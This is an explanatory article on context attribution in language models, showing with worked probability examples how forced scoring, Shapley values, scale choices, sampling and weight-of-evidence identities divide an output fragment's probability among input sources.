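# How parts of the input contribute to the probability of a language model's output

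## Language-model probabilities and additive contributions

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a question, and perhaps some documents, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and a chatbot writes its answer by choosing among those continuations piece by piece. The probabilities depend on the input, so adding an email that names a day usually makes that day a more probable answer. Input attribution is the attempt to measure how much each piece of the input raised or lowered the probability of a particular piece of output.

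Researchers use the term context attribution when the parts of the input are documents, sentences or earlier messages. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines it as giving every unit of the context a score for its contribution to the response. In *CONTEXTCITE*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used such scores to check generated statements, remove irrelevant text from a prompt and find passages that an attacker had planted there.

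An input part is a piece of the input that receives its own score, such as a token, a sentence or a retrieved document. The fragment is the piece of output text whose probability the method explains. A contribution is the number, positive or negative, that the method assigns to an input part or a group of parts.

### Tokens and the chain rule

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can use, has on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 entries, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. At each position the model computes one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Logits can take any value. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that are positive and add up to 1:

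p(token) = exp(logit of the token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

This gives the probability of one next token. For longer text the chain rule of probability multiplies the steps, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ | input) = p(t₁ | input) × p(t₂ | input, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | input, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "next" a probability of 0.30 as the first token of its answer, and gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.50 after "next". The answer "next Tuesday" then has a probability of 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15.

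Aboulalaâ stresses that a high probability shows that a text is typical, not that it is correct. An account of where a fragment's probability came from has the same limit. It can explain why the model gave "Tuesday" a high probability, but it can't establish whether the meeting is on Tuesday.

### Forced scoring

Measuring how a document changed the probability of "Tuesday" requires scoring that word with and without the document. If the model writes a fresh answer each time, it might write "early next week" on the second run, leaving nothing to compare. Forced scoring, which most papers call teacher forcing, avoids this problem. The researcher fixes the output text in advance, appends it to the input and runs the model over the whole sequence in a single pass, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes. At every position, the model produces a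 probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the researcher records the probability of the next token in the supplied text. Each prediction is conditioned on the supplied tokens before it, even if the model would have written something different.

*JET* (2026) defines the score using the model's full distribution, without sampling, applying a temperature (a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before a chatbot draws from it) or removing unlikely tokens. The score can therefore differ from how often a deployed chatbot, with its own settings, would produce the fragment.

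When the fragment is in the middle of an answer, as it often is, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the earlier part of the answer fixed and score only the fragment. For "Tuesday" in "The committee meets on Tuesday", they also condition on the four words before it. If a document also led the model to begin its answer with those words, the score for "Tuesday" does not include that influence.

Forced scoring takes less compute than generation because one pass covers the whole text, while generation needs a pass for every new token. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a model took 8.9 seconds to score the reference answers to 256 mathematics problems and 556.7 seconds to generate its own. The generated solutions contained about twice as many tokens, so the difference per token is smaller. Getting access to the probabilities is a bigger obstacle than compute. NVIDIA's inference software can return logits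 and log-probabilities for prompt tokens, according to the company's *Additional Outputs*. Commercial interfaces, however, often return them only for newly generated tokens. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) works around this by feeding the fixed text back one token at a time, which makes the work grow with the square of the text's length.

The joint probability of a long text can be inconveniently small even when every token is likely. For example, a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, because log(a × b) = log a + log b. With natural logarithms, which are measured in nats, each token contributes about −0.105 nats, for a total of about −10.5 nats.

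Adding a document to a language model's input changes a sentence's log-probability by the sum of the changes for its tokens. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) states this identity. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) applies it to plagiarism by scoring a fixed text with and without a suspected source and recording each token's gain in log-probability.

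This sum is over the tokens of the *output*, so it shows which words of an answer a document made more probable. When the input contains several documents, the chain rule over output tokens does not determine how to divide the gain among them.

### A score for every subset of the input

Dividing the gain among the input parts requires scores for inputs with some parts missing. The value function v(S) is the score of the fragment when only the input parts in the set S are present. So v(all) is the score on the full input, and v(none) is the baseline, the score with no parts present.

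The researcher chooses what remains in the input when none of the parts being scored are included. In *llmSHAP* (2025), the reference point is an empty string. Studies of retrieved documents normally keep the question in every run, because without it the output fragment would hardly be an answer to anything. The baseline then reflects the question and the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can produce without being given it in the input.

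An additive split is a set of contributions that satisfies

v(all) = v(none) + the sum of the contributions

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for explaining predictions, call this property completeness and regard it as the closest thing the field has to a common target. It is a weaker requirement than it looks because it is a single equation, which infinitely many sets of contributions satisfy when the input has two or more parts. It also applies only to the full input. The contributions could be used to predict v for every subset, by adding those of the parts present to v(none), but these predictions are all correct only when each part has the same effect regardless of which other parts are present.

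Sarpong and Commey give a small example in which two correct calculations divide credit for the same output differently because they measure from different baselines. The function multiplies two inputs, x₁ × x₂, and is evaluated where both equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), two standard methods give each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), one of those methods, integrated gradients, gives all the credit to x₂, because only x₂ has changed from the baseline.

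### Contribution, support and training data

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of attribution. Contributive attribution, the sense used here, means finding the sources that made a model produce a statement. Corroborative attribution means finding sources that support the statement. It compares two texts, so the result doesn't depend on which model wrote the statement.

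Worledge and colleagues defined contributive attribution only for training data. Their counterfactual is a model trained without a given document. Retraining a large model once per document is infeasible, so researchers in that field use approximations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the context, where the counterfactual requires one more pass in which the same trained model reads a shorter input. The resulting number applies only to the input of a single run and does not show which training documents gave the model its knowledge.

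A source can contribute to a statement without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a model misreads a fact in its context and generates a false statement. No source supports that statement, but the misread sentence caused it, so a contribution score should identify that sentence.

A document can also support an answer while adding little to its probability. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the question of Germany's capital as an example. A model may write "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then look for a document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct, but the model did not need the document. The probability of "Berlin" without any documents, v(none), might already be 0.97, so any document could add at most 0.03, however clearly it supports the answer.

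Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were of this after-the-fact kind. That result is dated because it comes from one commercial model of the time, and the test lacked a control that *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) added when reproducing it. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), Abbas, Zia and Windridge tested six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. They took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that repeats the original value must have it from memory. Across the six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could decide. The rate depends on how implausible the false date is. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3%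 when it moved by more than a century.

In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the claims answered from memory still carried a citation. Abbas and colleagues then applied the usual check for support, an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. For all six models, it did no better than chance at separating claims made from memory from claims based on the passages. These models are small by current standards, and the rates may differ in larger ones. Whether a passage supports an answer and whether the model relied on it are still separate questions in larger models, because a passage can agree with an answer that the model produced from memory.

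### Two sources and one Tuesday

An invented example makes the problem of division concrete. A user asks on which day a committee meets and supplies two sources: A, a message from the secretary, and B, a room booking. The fragment is "Tuesday". Forced scoring under the four possible inputs gives these values:

| Sources present | Probability of "Tuesday" | Rise over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | – |
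| A only | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The sources together lift the probability by 0.70. How much of that belongs to A and how much to B?

Crediting each source with its effect alone, 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, does not account for the model's full score. Added to the baseline of 0.10, these contributions give 0.50, but the score with both sources is 0.80. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both sources are present, and there is no evident reason to assign it to either one. Assigning it all to A gives contributions of 0.60 for A and 0.10 for B, while assigning it all to B gives 0.30 and 0.40. Both splits satisfy the additive formula, but A matters six times as much as B under the first and less than B under the second.

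Such gaps can be small in practice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, two of which account for nearly all of the context's effect on the answer's probability p. Removing both sentences changed the answer's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by about the sum of the changes from removing each one separately. But two tokens may also have an effect together and none separately. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes, lists this case among the failures of linear attribution methods.

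### What any method has to settle

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sorted 26 methods of explaining predictions by three decisions: how the method removes part of the input, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results as a score for each part. Any choice for one decision can be combined with any choice for the others. The "Tuesday" example involves all three decisions and a fourth about computation.

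Dividing a probability among parts of the input requires choosing a scale and a way to remove a part. The table uses plain probabilities, and the shortfall of 0.30 would be different on a logarithmic or log-odds scale. To remove a source, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete its text and note that a placeholder could replace it, while *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) drops the information that a token adds to the conditional probability. Each of these methods can give a different value in the "B only" row.

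The joint effect can be reported separately as an interaction or divided among the sources by a rule. The Shapley value, for example, averages each source's contribution over all the orders in which the sources could be added. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method relies on assumptions, and they cite earlier work in which six methods' explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5.

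Filling the table takes one pass of the model for each subset of the sources. Two sources have four subsets, so they need four passes. Twenty sources have about a million subsets, which is roughly where Sarpong and Commey put the limit of exact calculation. The 98 sentences about Antarctica have some 3 × 10²⁹ subsets, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model on 32 of them.

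## Which probability of a fragment is split

In the committee example, 0.80 was the probability that the model would write "Tuesday" right after a fixed opening. Someone who asks why the answer names Tuesday may mean a different event, such as the model writing that whole answer or mentioning Tuesday anywhere in its answer. The choice of event affects the contributions, because a source can raise one of these probabilities and leave another unchanged.

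### Next text, whole response or any mention

Let x be the input, h the output text before the fragment, and f₁, …, fₘ the fragment's tokens. The fixed-prefix probability treats the fragment as the next text after h:

p(f | x, h) = p(f₁ | x, h) × p(f₂ | x, h, f₁) × … × p(fₘ | x, h, f₁, …, fₘ₋₁)

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this probability for a single statement. For a complete answer y they use the whole-response probability, which also includes the probability of the opening:

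p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) × p(end | x, y)

The last factor is the probability that the model stops after y. Without it, the product is the probability that a response begins with y, rather than the probability that y is the whole response. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two probabilities in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the whole response as its attribution target.

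The appearance probability covers every response that contains the fragment, wherever it stands:

P(f appears | x) = sum of p(y | x) over all responses y that contain f

Suppose the model opens its answer with "The committee meets on" with probability 0.15, continues with "Tuesday" with probability 0.80, and then stops with probability 0.90. The fixed-prefix probability of "Tuesday" is 0.80, and the whole-response probability is 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.108. The appearance probability could be 0.85, because responses such as "It's on Tuesday" and "Tuesday at ten" also count.

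Any of these probabilities can serve as the value function v(S), with x replaced by an input that contains only the parts in S. When the question is about the day of the meeting, a drawback of the whole-response probability is that it gives credit to a source that makes the model write "committee" instead of "board", even if that source has no bearing on the day.

### Estimating how often a fragment appears

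Calculating the appearance probability exactly is usually infeasible. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models*, represent all possible outputs as a tree in which every branch adds one token. They give the vocabulary size of an OpenAI tokenizer as 199,997 tokens, which allows about 40 billion two-token outputs. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) considers questions such as whether an event will occur at least once in the next K steps. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the computation needed for an exact answer typically grows as V^(K−1) or faster.

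We can estimate the sum by sampling M responses to the same input and taking the share that contain the fragment. Each response either contains the fragment or doesn't, so the standard error of this share is √(p(1 − p)/M), where p is the fragment's probability. For p = 0.8 and 400 samples, the standard error is √(0.16/400) = 0.02, and about 95% of such estimates would fall between 0.76 and 0.84. Halving the standard error would take 1,600 samples.

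A contribution is calculated from several estimates, so it combines their errors. Suppose the four numbers in the committee example were appearance probabilities, each estimated from 400 responses. Removing B lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.40, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.16/400 + 0.24/400), or about 0.03. The joint effect of 0.30 is calculated from all four estimates and has a standard error of about 0.04. Removing each of the 98 sentences about Antarctica in turn would take 99 × 400 = 39,600 generated answers, while forced scoring of a fixed answer would take 99 passes.

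The probability of a rare fragment is harder to estimate. A fragment with an appearance probability of 0.001 is absent from a set of 400 responses about two times in three, and the estimate is then zero, which has no logarithm. Re and colleagues measured the problem on GPT-2, a 2019 model, with 7,647 target phrases of one to six words. With 4,000 samples, plain counting estimated frequency with a relative standard error of 20% or less for only 11.4% of the phrases. None of the phrases with seven or more tokens appeared, even in 4 million samples.

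Their alternative met the same threshold for 79.7% of the phrases, also from 4,000 samples. At each position in a sampled text, it calculates the probability that the phrase would start there and run to its end, then adds up these probabilities instead of counting actual occurrences. This takes extra compute, but with compute held equal, the variance for the median phrase was 1.24% of the variance of plain counting, among the 3,700 phrases with usable estimates. The method estimates how often a phrase occurs, which differs from the appearance probability when a response can contain the phrase more than once. Re and colleagues did not apply it to attribution.

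Another way to reduce the noise is importance sampling, which draws samples from a more convenient distribution and weights them to correct for the difference. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022), an early work on the problem, used it to improve on plain simulation. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) avoids sampling. Its goal is to steer models away from toxic text, which requires the probability that a finished text will have some property. It approximates the language model with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model that allows an exact sum over all continuations if the property is a product of one weight per token. The absence of "Tuesday" has this form when the word is a single token, with weight 0 for "Tuesday" and weight 1 for every other token. The result has no sampling error, but it is exact only for the simpler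 model.

Unlike forced scoring of a fixed text, sampling lets the researcher decide afterwards what counts as the same fragment. Herbold and Lemmerich describe grouping outputs by meaning, so that "Edinburgh" and "Edinborough" count as one answer.

### Influence through earlier output

The fixed-prefix probability can miss all of an input part's influence on the answer when that part shaped the prefix. Suppose source A states that the committee meets the day after the Monday briefing, and the model answers, "It meets the day after the Monday briefing, so on Tuesday." Given the words before "Tuesday", the model assigns "Tuesday" a probability of 0.97 with or without A, so A contributes nothing to the fixed-prefix probability. But A raises the probability of those earlier words from 0.001 to 0.50. The joint probability of the earlier words and "Tuesday" therefore rises from 0.00097 to 0.485,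 a factor of 500, and the whole increase comes from the earlier words.

Zero correctly measures what A still adds after the model has written the opening, but it is misleading about where the model got the day.

The gap matters most when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise methods that score the direct effect of the prompt on each output token and discard the effects of earlier output. Their method, CAGE, scores the effect of every earlier sentence, in the prompt or the output, on each output sentence. It then sets negative scores to zero, rescales the others so that they add up to 1, and traces the shares that went to output sentences back to the prompt.

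Suppose the last sentence of an answer gets 0.7 of its score from an earlier sentence and 0.3 from source B, while the earlier sentence gets 0.9 from source A and 0.1 from B. A's share of the last sentence's score is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and B's is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. Discarding the earlier sentence would leave B with 0.3 and A with nothing. For longer answers, CAGE puts the shares in a matrix W and calculates the sum over all paths as W(I − W)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

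Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic word problems, with irrelevant sentences inserted between the relevant ones. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, one for each pairing of five scoring methods with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the scores came from replacing one sentence at a time, coverage for Qwen 3 8B rose from 0.230 to 0.425. This measure assumes that the model relied about equally on all the relevant sentences, which may not be true. A deletion test avoids that assumption by removing the highest-scoring sentences first and recording how fast the probability of the original output falls. CAGE did better in all 40 deletion comparisons on the word problems.

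The shares add up to 1 no matter how much the input changed the score, so they are not an additive split of the fragment's probability. They also can't show that a source made the fragment less probable, because they are never negative. Walker and Ewetz report that allowing negative values made the results substantially worse.

The input's direct influence also varies over the course of a response. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured the ratio of the input's average score to the average score of all earlier text on mathematics, general-knowledge and logic problems. The ratio started high, fell as the model developed its reasoning, and rose again to a peak between about 50% and 80% of the way through. The paper interprets this rise as the model returning to the question to check an answer it has reached. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies the same distinction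 between direct and indirect contributions to models that read images as well as text.

### Contributions to each output token

The log-probability of a phrase is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so we can break down the contributions to a phrase by token. Suppose the fragment is "next Tuesday", and the probabilities of "Tuesday" after "next" come from the committee example. The table shows how far each log-probability falls when one source is removed. The logarithms are base 2, so a fall of one bit means the probability halves.

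| Source removed | "next" | "Tuesday" after "next" | "next Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 → 0.50: 0 bits | 0.80 → 0.20: 2 bits | 0.40 → 0.10: 2 bits |
| B | 0.50 → 0.25: 1 bit | 0.80 → 0.40: 1 bit | 0.40 → 0.10: 2 bits |

A and B have the same total, but A affects only the day, while B also affects the word "next". Probabilities don't add up across tokens in this way. Removing B lowers the two token probabilities by 0.25 and 0.40, but lowers the probability of the phrase by only 0.30.

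Each row adds up for any method that calculates contributions as a fixed weighted sum of scores, including the leave-one-out scores in the table and Shapley values. Several methods in Captum, a software library for attribution, return such a table and can add up the scores over a chosen span of output, according to its documentation, *LLM Attribution Classes*. Captum's Lime and KernelShap methods return only one set of scores for the full output. The library uses log-probabilities by default and offers plain probabilities as an option.

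### The same sources on three scales

The remainder of 0.30 in the committee example depends on the scale, and in log-probability it disappears:

| Scale | A alone | B alone | Both | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.70 | +0.30 |
| Log-probability (bits) | +2 | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Log-odds (natural log) | +1.79 | +0.81 | +3.58 | +0.98 |

Source A multiplies the baseline probability of 0.10 by 4, and B multiplies it by 2. Together they multiply it by 8, which is 4 × 2, so their effects on the log probability add up with no remainder. However, A multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by 6, and B multiplies them by 2.25. If the effects were independent on this scale, the combined factor would be 13.5, but it is 36. The remainder in the log odds is therefore ln(36/13.5), or about 0.98.

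Whether two sources "interact" therefore depends partly on the scale. Some joint effects leave a remainder on all three scales, and on any other scale that rises with probability. This happens when neither source changes the probability alone but the two together do, or when A raises the probability if B is absent and lowers it if B is present. In other cases, anyone claiming that two sources act independently or reinforce each other needs to name the scale.

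Probabilities are easy to interpret, but they leave little room for change near 0 and 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose log-odds because they fit a linear formula to the scores, and a linear formula fitted directly to probabilities can predict values below 0 or above 1. Log-probabilities, unlike log-odds, add up over tokens. But log-probabilities give as much weight to a rise from 0.000001 to 0.001 as to a rise from 0.001 to 1, though few users would notice the first. For whole responses, the choice between log-probability and log-odds rarely matters, because the probability of a long text is so small that the two are almost equal.

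The scale also does not affect the order of leave-one-out scores. Each score compares the full input with the input missing one part, so the part whose removal leaves the lowest probability ranks first on every scale. The scale can change the order for methods that average over several combinations of parts.

### When the model returns only text

All three scales need probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide for a fixed text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that works with or without them. When probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. Averaging instead of adding divides every contribution by the same number, so their proportions stay the same.

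When only text is available, the model writes a new answer to each shortened input, and MExGen scores how similar that answer is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns an output into a number, and they tried five that need only text. One compares the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. BERTScore, an established measure, uses embeddings to compare the answers word by word. BART and SUMM use a second language model to calculate how probable the original answer is given the new one. The fifth uses an entailment model's log-odds that the new answer follows from the original.

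These scores do not measure the probability of a fragment. In the paper's illustration, the original answer is that Beyoncé "was born and raised in Houston". The shorter answer "She was born in Houston" scores only 0.4, although it names the same city. Scoring each answer 1 if it mentions Houston and 0 otherwise, then averaging over many samples, would estimate the appearance probability. With a single answer per input, a fall in the probability of "Houston" from 0.9 to 0.6 might not show up.

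Monteiro Paes and colleagues first checked whether the scalarizers rank the input parts in the same order. On 1,000 news articles summarised by DistilBART, a small model with 306 million parameters, the rank correlations between log-probability and the text-based scores were 0.43 to 0.58. The text-based scores agreed more closely with one another, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.95. On a question-answering task with another small model, Flan-T5-Large, the text-based scores' correlations with log-probability were 0.44 to 0.47.

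They then removed the highest-ranked parts of each news article, up to 20% of its tokens, and used each scalarizer in turn to measure how much the output changed. Rankings generally did best when evaluated with the same scalarizer that produced them. Log-probability rankings did well under every scalarizer, so the paper recommends log-probability when it is available. Among the text-based scores, BERTScore came closest to log-probability.

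The same deletion test was used to compare MExGen with asking the model which parts of the input mattered most. Scores are areas under the curve of output change, and higher is better. For news summaries by Granite 3.3 8B, MExGen's best variant scored 19.0 with log-probability, and the model's own ranking scored 9.5. With the text-based BART score, they scored 15.4 and 12.4. The gap was smaller for the larger DeepSeek-V3 on a second news dataset, where its own ranking scored 13.5 and MExGen scored 14.1. These models are no longer current, and the gap may differ for newer ones.

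In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company, 57% thought that the text-based explanations, which used BERTScore, better explained how the model had produced a summary, and 35% chose those that used log-probability. The participants judged highlighted passages from ten articles and could not see what happened when a passage was removed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that the deletion tests measured faithfulness more directly than the survey, which measured how faithful the explanations seemed.

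## Splits that follow from the rules of probability

Three identities from probability theory split the score on the full input into a sum over its parts, without a separate rule for dividing credit. The identities rest on different assumptions, and an ordinary language model is guaranteed to satisfy only the weakest assumptions.

### Revealing the sources one at a time

Take the log-probability of the fragment y with no sources present, then add source A, then source B. The question and any fixed earlier output stay in the input throughout, so the formulas leave them out. Adding and subtracting the middle value, log p(y | A), gives

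log p(y | A, B) − log p(y) = [log p(y | A) − log p(y)] + [log p(y | A, B) − log p(y | A)]

The first bracket is A's contribution and the second is B's. With n input parts there are n brackets:

log p(y | x₁, …, xₙ) − log p(y) = sum over i of [log p(y | x₁, …, xᵢ) − log p(y | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

Every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last values remain. The identity requires no assumptions about the model or the sources, and it holds for any list of n + 1 numbers, including log-odds. Computing the values takes n + 1 passes of forced scoring.

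In information theory, each bracket is a pointwise conditional mutual information. This quantity compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated, in a given setting:

pmi(y; B | A) = log [ p(y, B | A) / ( p(y | A) × p(B | A) ) ]

By the chain rule, the numerator equals p(y | A, B) × p(B | A). The factor p(B | A) cancels, which leaves log p(y | A, B) − log p(y | A). *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) proves this identity for the older and more recent parts of a text, and scores each token by how much the older part helps predict it. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same derivation to find tokens that are specific to the nearby context rather than common everywhere.

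Interpreting the steps as mutual information requires an assumption that the subtraction doesn't. Mutual information is symmetric, so B should raise the probability of y by the same factor as y raises the probability of B. This holds only if all the probabilities come from one joint distribution, in which p(y | A) is the average of p(y | A, B) over every text that could replace B. Deleting B gives the model's probability of y after a shorter prompt, which need not equal that average. The steps still add up exactly, but they may not be mutual information in the strict sense.

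### The choice of order

The committee example gives different contributions in log-odds depending on which source comes first:

| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.79 | 1.79 | 3.58 |
| B, then A | 2.77 | 0.81 | 3.58 |

If A is added first, it multiplies the odds of "Tuesday" by 6, which increases the log-odds by ln 6, or 1.79. If A is added after B, it raises the odds from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16, which increases the log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77. The difference of 0.98 is the remainder from the comparison of scales, and it counts toward the contribution of whichever source is added second. The order makes no difference in log-probability because this example has no remainder on that scale.

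So A and B are equally important in one row, but A is more than three times as important in the other. Ten input parts can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The Shapley value averages over all of these orders, while a sequential split uses only one, so using it requires a reason for choosing that order.

Sometimes the parts of the input have a natural order. A model writes the steps of its reasoning in sequence, so *Think or Not?* (2025) adds them to the question one at a time and records how each step changes the log-probability of the correct answer. Its formula subtracts the new value from the old one, so a helpful step gets a negative number. Two documents that a search engine returned for the same question have no such order.

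The order in which a researcher reveals the sources is separate from their order in the prompt. Both rows of the table use the same full prompt, with A printed above B. Printing B above A creates a different input, so the total may change.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, applied the log-odds version to biology. They gave a model a hypothesis, for example that a drug raises the activity of a gene in a certain line of cancer cells, followed by up to 16 experimental results, one after another. After each result the model stated a probability that the hypothesis was true. Igoe and colleagues expressed each change in probability in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. On that scale, source A adds 7.8 decibans if it comes first and 12.0 if it comes second.

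The models showed order effects. They also overreacted, moving their stated odds further than the outcomes justified. Igoe and colleagues could establish the overreaction because they knew which hypotheses were true. After additional training that rewarded accurate probabilities, one open model changed its odds by close to the right amount.

Igoe and colleagues used probabilities that a model writes in its answer. Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* that these can differ from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. The steps therefore do not split the probability of an output fragment.

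### Context-length probing

In running text, words can be added one at a time, starting with the nearest and working backwards. Cífka and Liutkus (2022) were early to apply this order to language models, in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*. They recorded a model's prediction of the next token from only the last token, then from the last two, and so on up to 1,023. Each added token gets credit for the change it causes in the prediction.

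Doing this for every word of a document of N tokens takes only about N passes, one for each starting point, because each pass yields many of the values. In a pass that starts at token 5, for example, the model predicts token 10 from five tokens of context, token 11 from six, and so on.

Cífka and Liutkus did not base their main score on the probability of the word that actually came next, because many other words might have been plausible. They compared whole distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

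D(c) = sum over all tokens w of p_full(w) × log [ p_full(w) / p_c(w) ]

Here p_c is the prediction from the last c tokens, and p_full is the prediction from the longest context. A token's score is the amount by which the divergence D falls when that token is added to the context. D is zero at full length, so the scores add up to the divergence at the shortest length and thus split the change in the whole prediction. An online demonstration of the method also offers scores based on the log-probability of the actual next token, which are the sequential split of a fragment's log-probability.

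In a passage that ends "mortally afraid of birds", the words "owl" and "swooped" from several sentences earlier caused some of the larger changes in the prediction of "birds". Cífka and Liutkus warn that a high score means a word adds something beyond what the text after it provides, not that the word is important in isolation. If a passage mentions an owl twice, the mention nearer the predicted word is added to the context first, and the earlier one may then add nothing.

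Their measurements covered eight documents and three models, the largest with 6 billion parameters. Most of the improvement in prediction came as the context grew from 8 to 256 tokens, and the average size of a token's score fell roughly in proportion to its distance. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how many of the most recent tokens a model needed to rank the correct next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. The last 96 tokens were enough for 75% to 80% of their sequences from long documents.

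That figure excludes every sequence for which the model was wrong or unsure even with the full text, as well as changes in probability that don't affect the most likely token's lead. When Vakilian and colleagues required the whole distribution to be close to the one produced with the full text, the models needed more of the text. Distant input can therefore keep changing a fragment's probability after the most likely token stops changing, and an additive split would include those changes.

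### Weight of evidence

The order would stop mattering if each source changed the score by the same amount whatever came before it. Bayes' rule shows when this happens on the log-odds scale. Let F be the event that the fragment is the next text. Then

P(F | A, B) = P(F) × P(A, B | F) / P(A, B)

P(not F | A, B) = P(not F) × P(A, B | not F) / P(A, B)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(A, B). Taking logarithms gives

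log-odds(F | A, B) = log-odds(F) + log [ P(A, B | F) / P(A, B | not F) ]

The last term, the weight of evidence, measures how much more probable the sources are if the fragment occurs than if it doesn't. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the idea to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1878 and credit the statistician I. J. Good with popularising it. In their example, a fever is twice as likely in a patient with flu as in one without, so it doubles the odds of flu and has a weight of log 2, however common flu is.

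Up to this point the derivation assumes only that the probabilities come from one joint distribution. Getting a separate term for each source takes conditional independence: A and B must be independent given that the fragment occurs, and also independent given that it does not. Then P(A, B | F) = P(A | F) × P(B | F), the same holds for "not F", and

log-odds(F | A, B) = log-odds(F) + log [ P(A | F) / P(A | not F) ] + log [ P(B | F) / P(B | not F) ]

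*The Mathematics of Questions* (2025) states the same condition for adding weights of evidence, that the pieces of evidence are independent given either answer to a yes-or-no question. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple and long-established prediction method, assumes this independence for all its input variables. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, show that adding a variable to such a classifier changes the log-odds by the same amount whichever other variables are present. The contributions are therefore the same in every order, so averaging over orders doesn't change them. The Shapley values still differ from the weights of evidence by a constant for each variable, because they are measured from the variable's average effect in the data instead of from zero.

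In the committee example, adding the separate weights of A and B to the baseline log-odds would give "Tuesday" a probability of 0.60, but the model gave it 0.80. So either the two sources are not conditionally independent or the model does not combine them by Bayes' rule.

### Why related sentences break the sum

Conditionally independent sources can still agree with each other. The secretary's message and the room booking should name the same day, since both depend on when the meeting is. They are conditionally independent if reading one doesn't help someone who already knows the day predict the other.

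A copied sentence violates this. Suppose B is a forwarded copy of A, and A alone raises the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.10 to 0.40. Once A is known, the copy is certain whether or not the meeting is on Tuesday, so its weight is log(1/1) = 0 and the probability should stay at 0.40. Adding the two separate weights counts the message twice, which multiplies the odds by 36 and gives a probability of 0.80.

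Sentences that complete each other cause the opposite error. "The briefing is on Monday" and "The committee meets the day after the briefing" together imply that the committee meets on Tuesday. Each sentence hardly favours Tuesday by itself, so if they are weighted separately, both weights are near zero and so is their sum.

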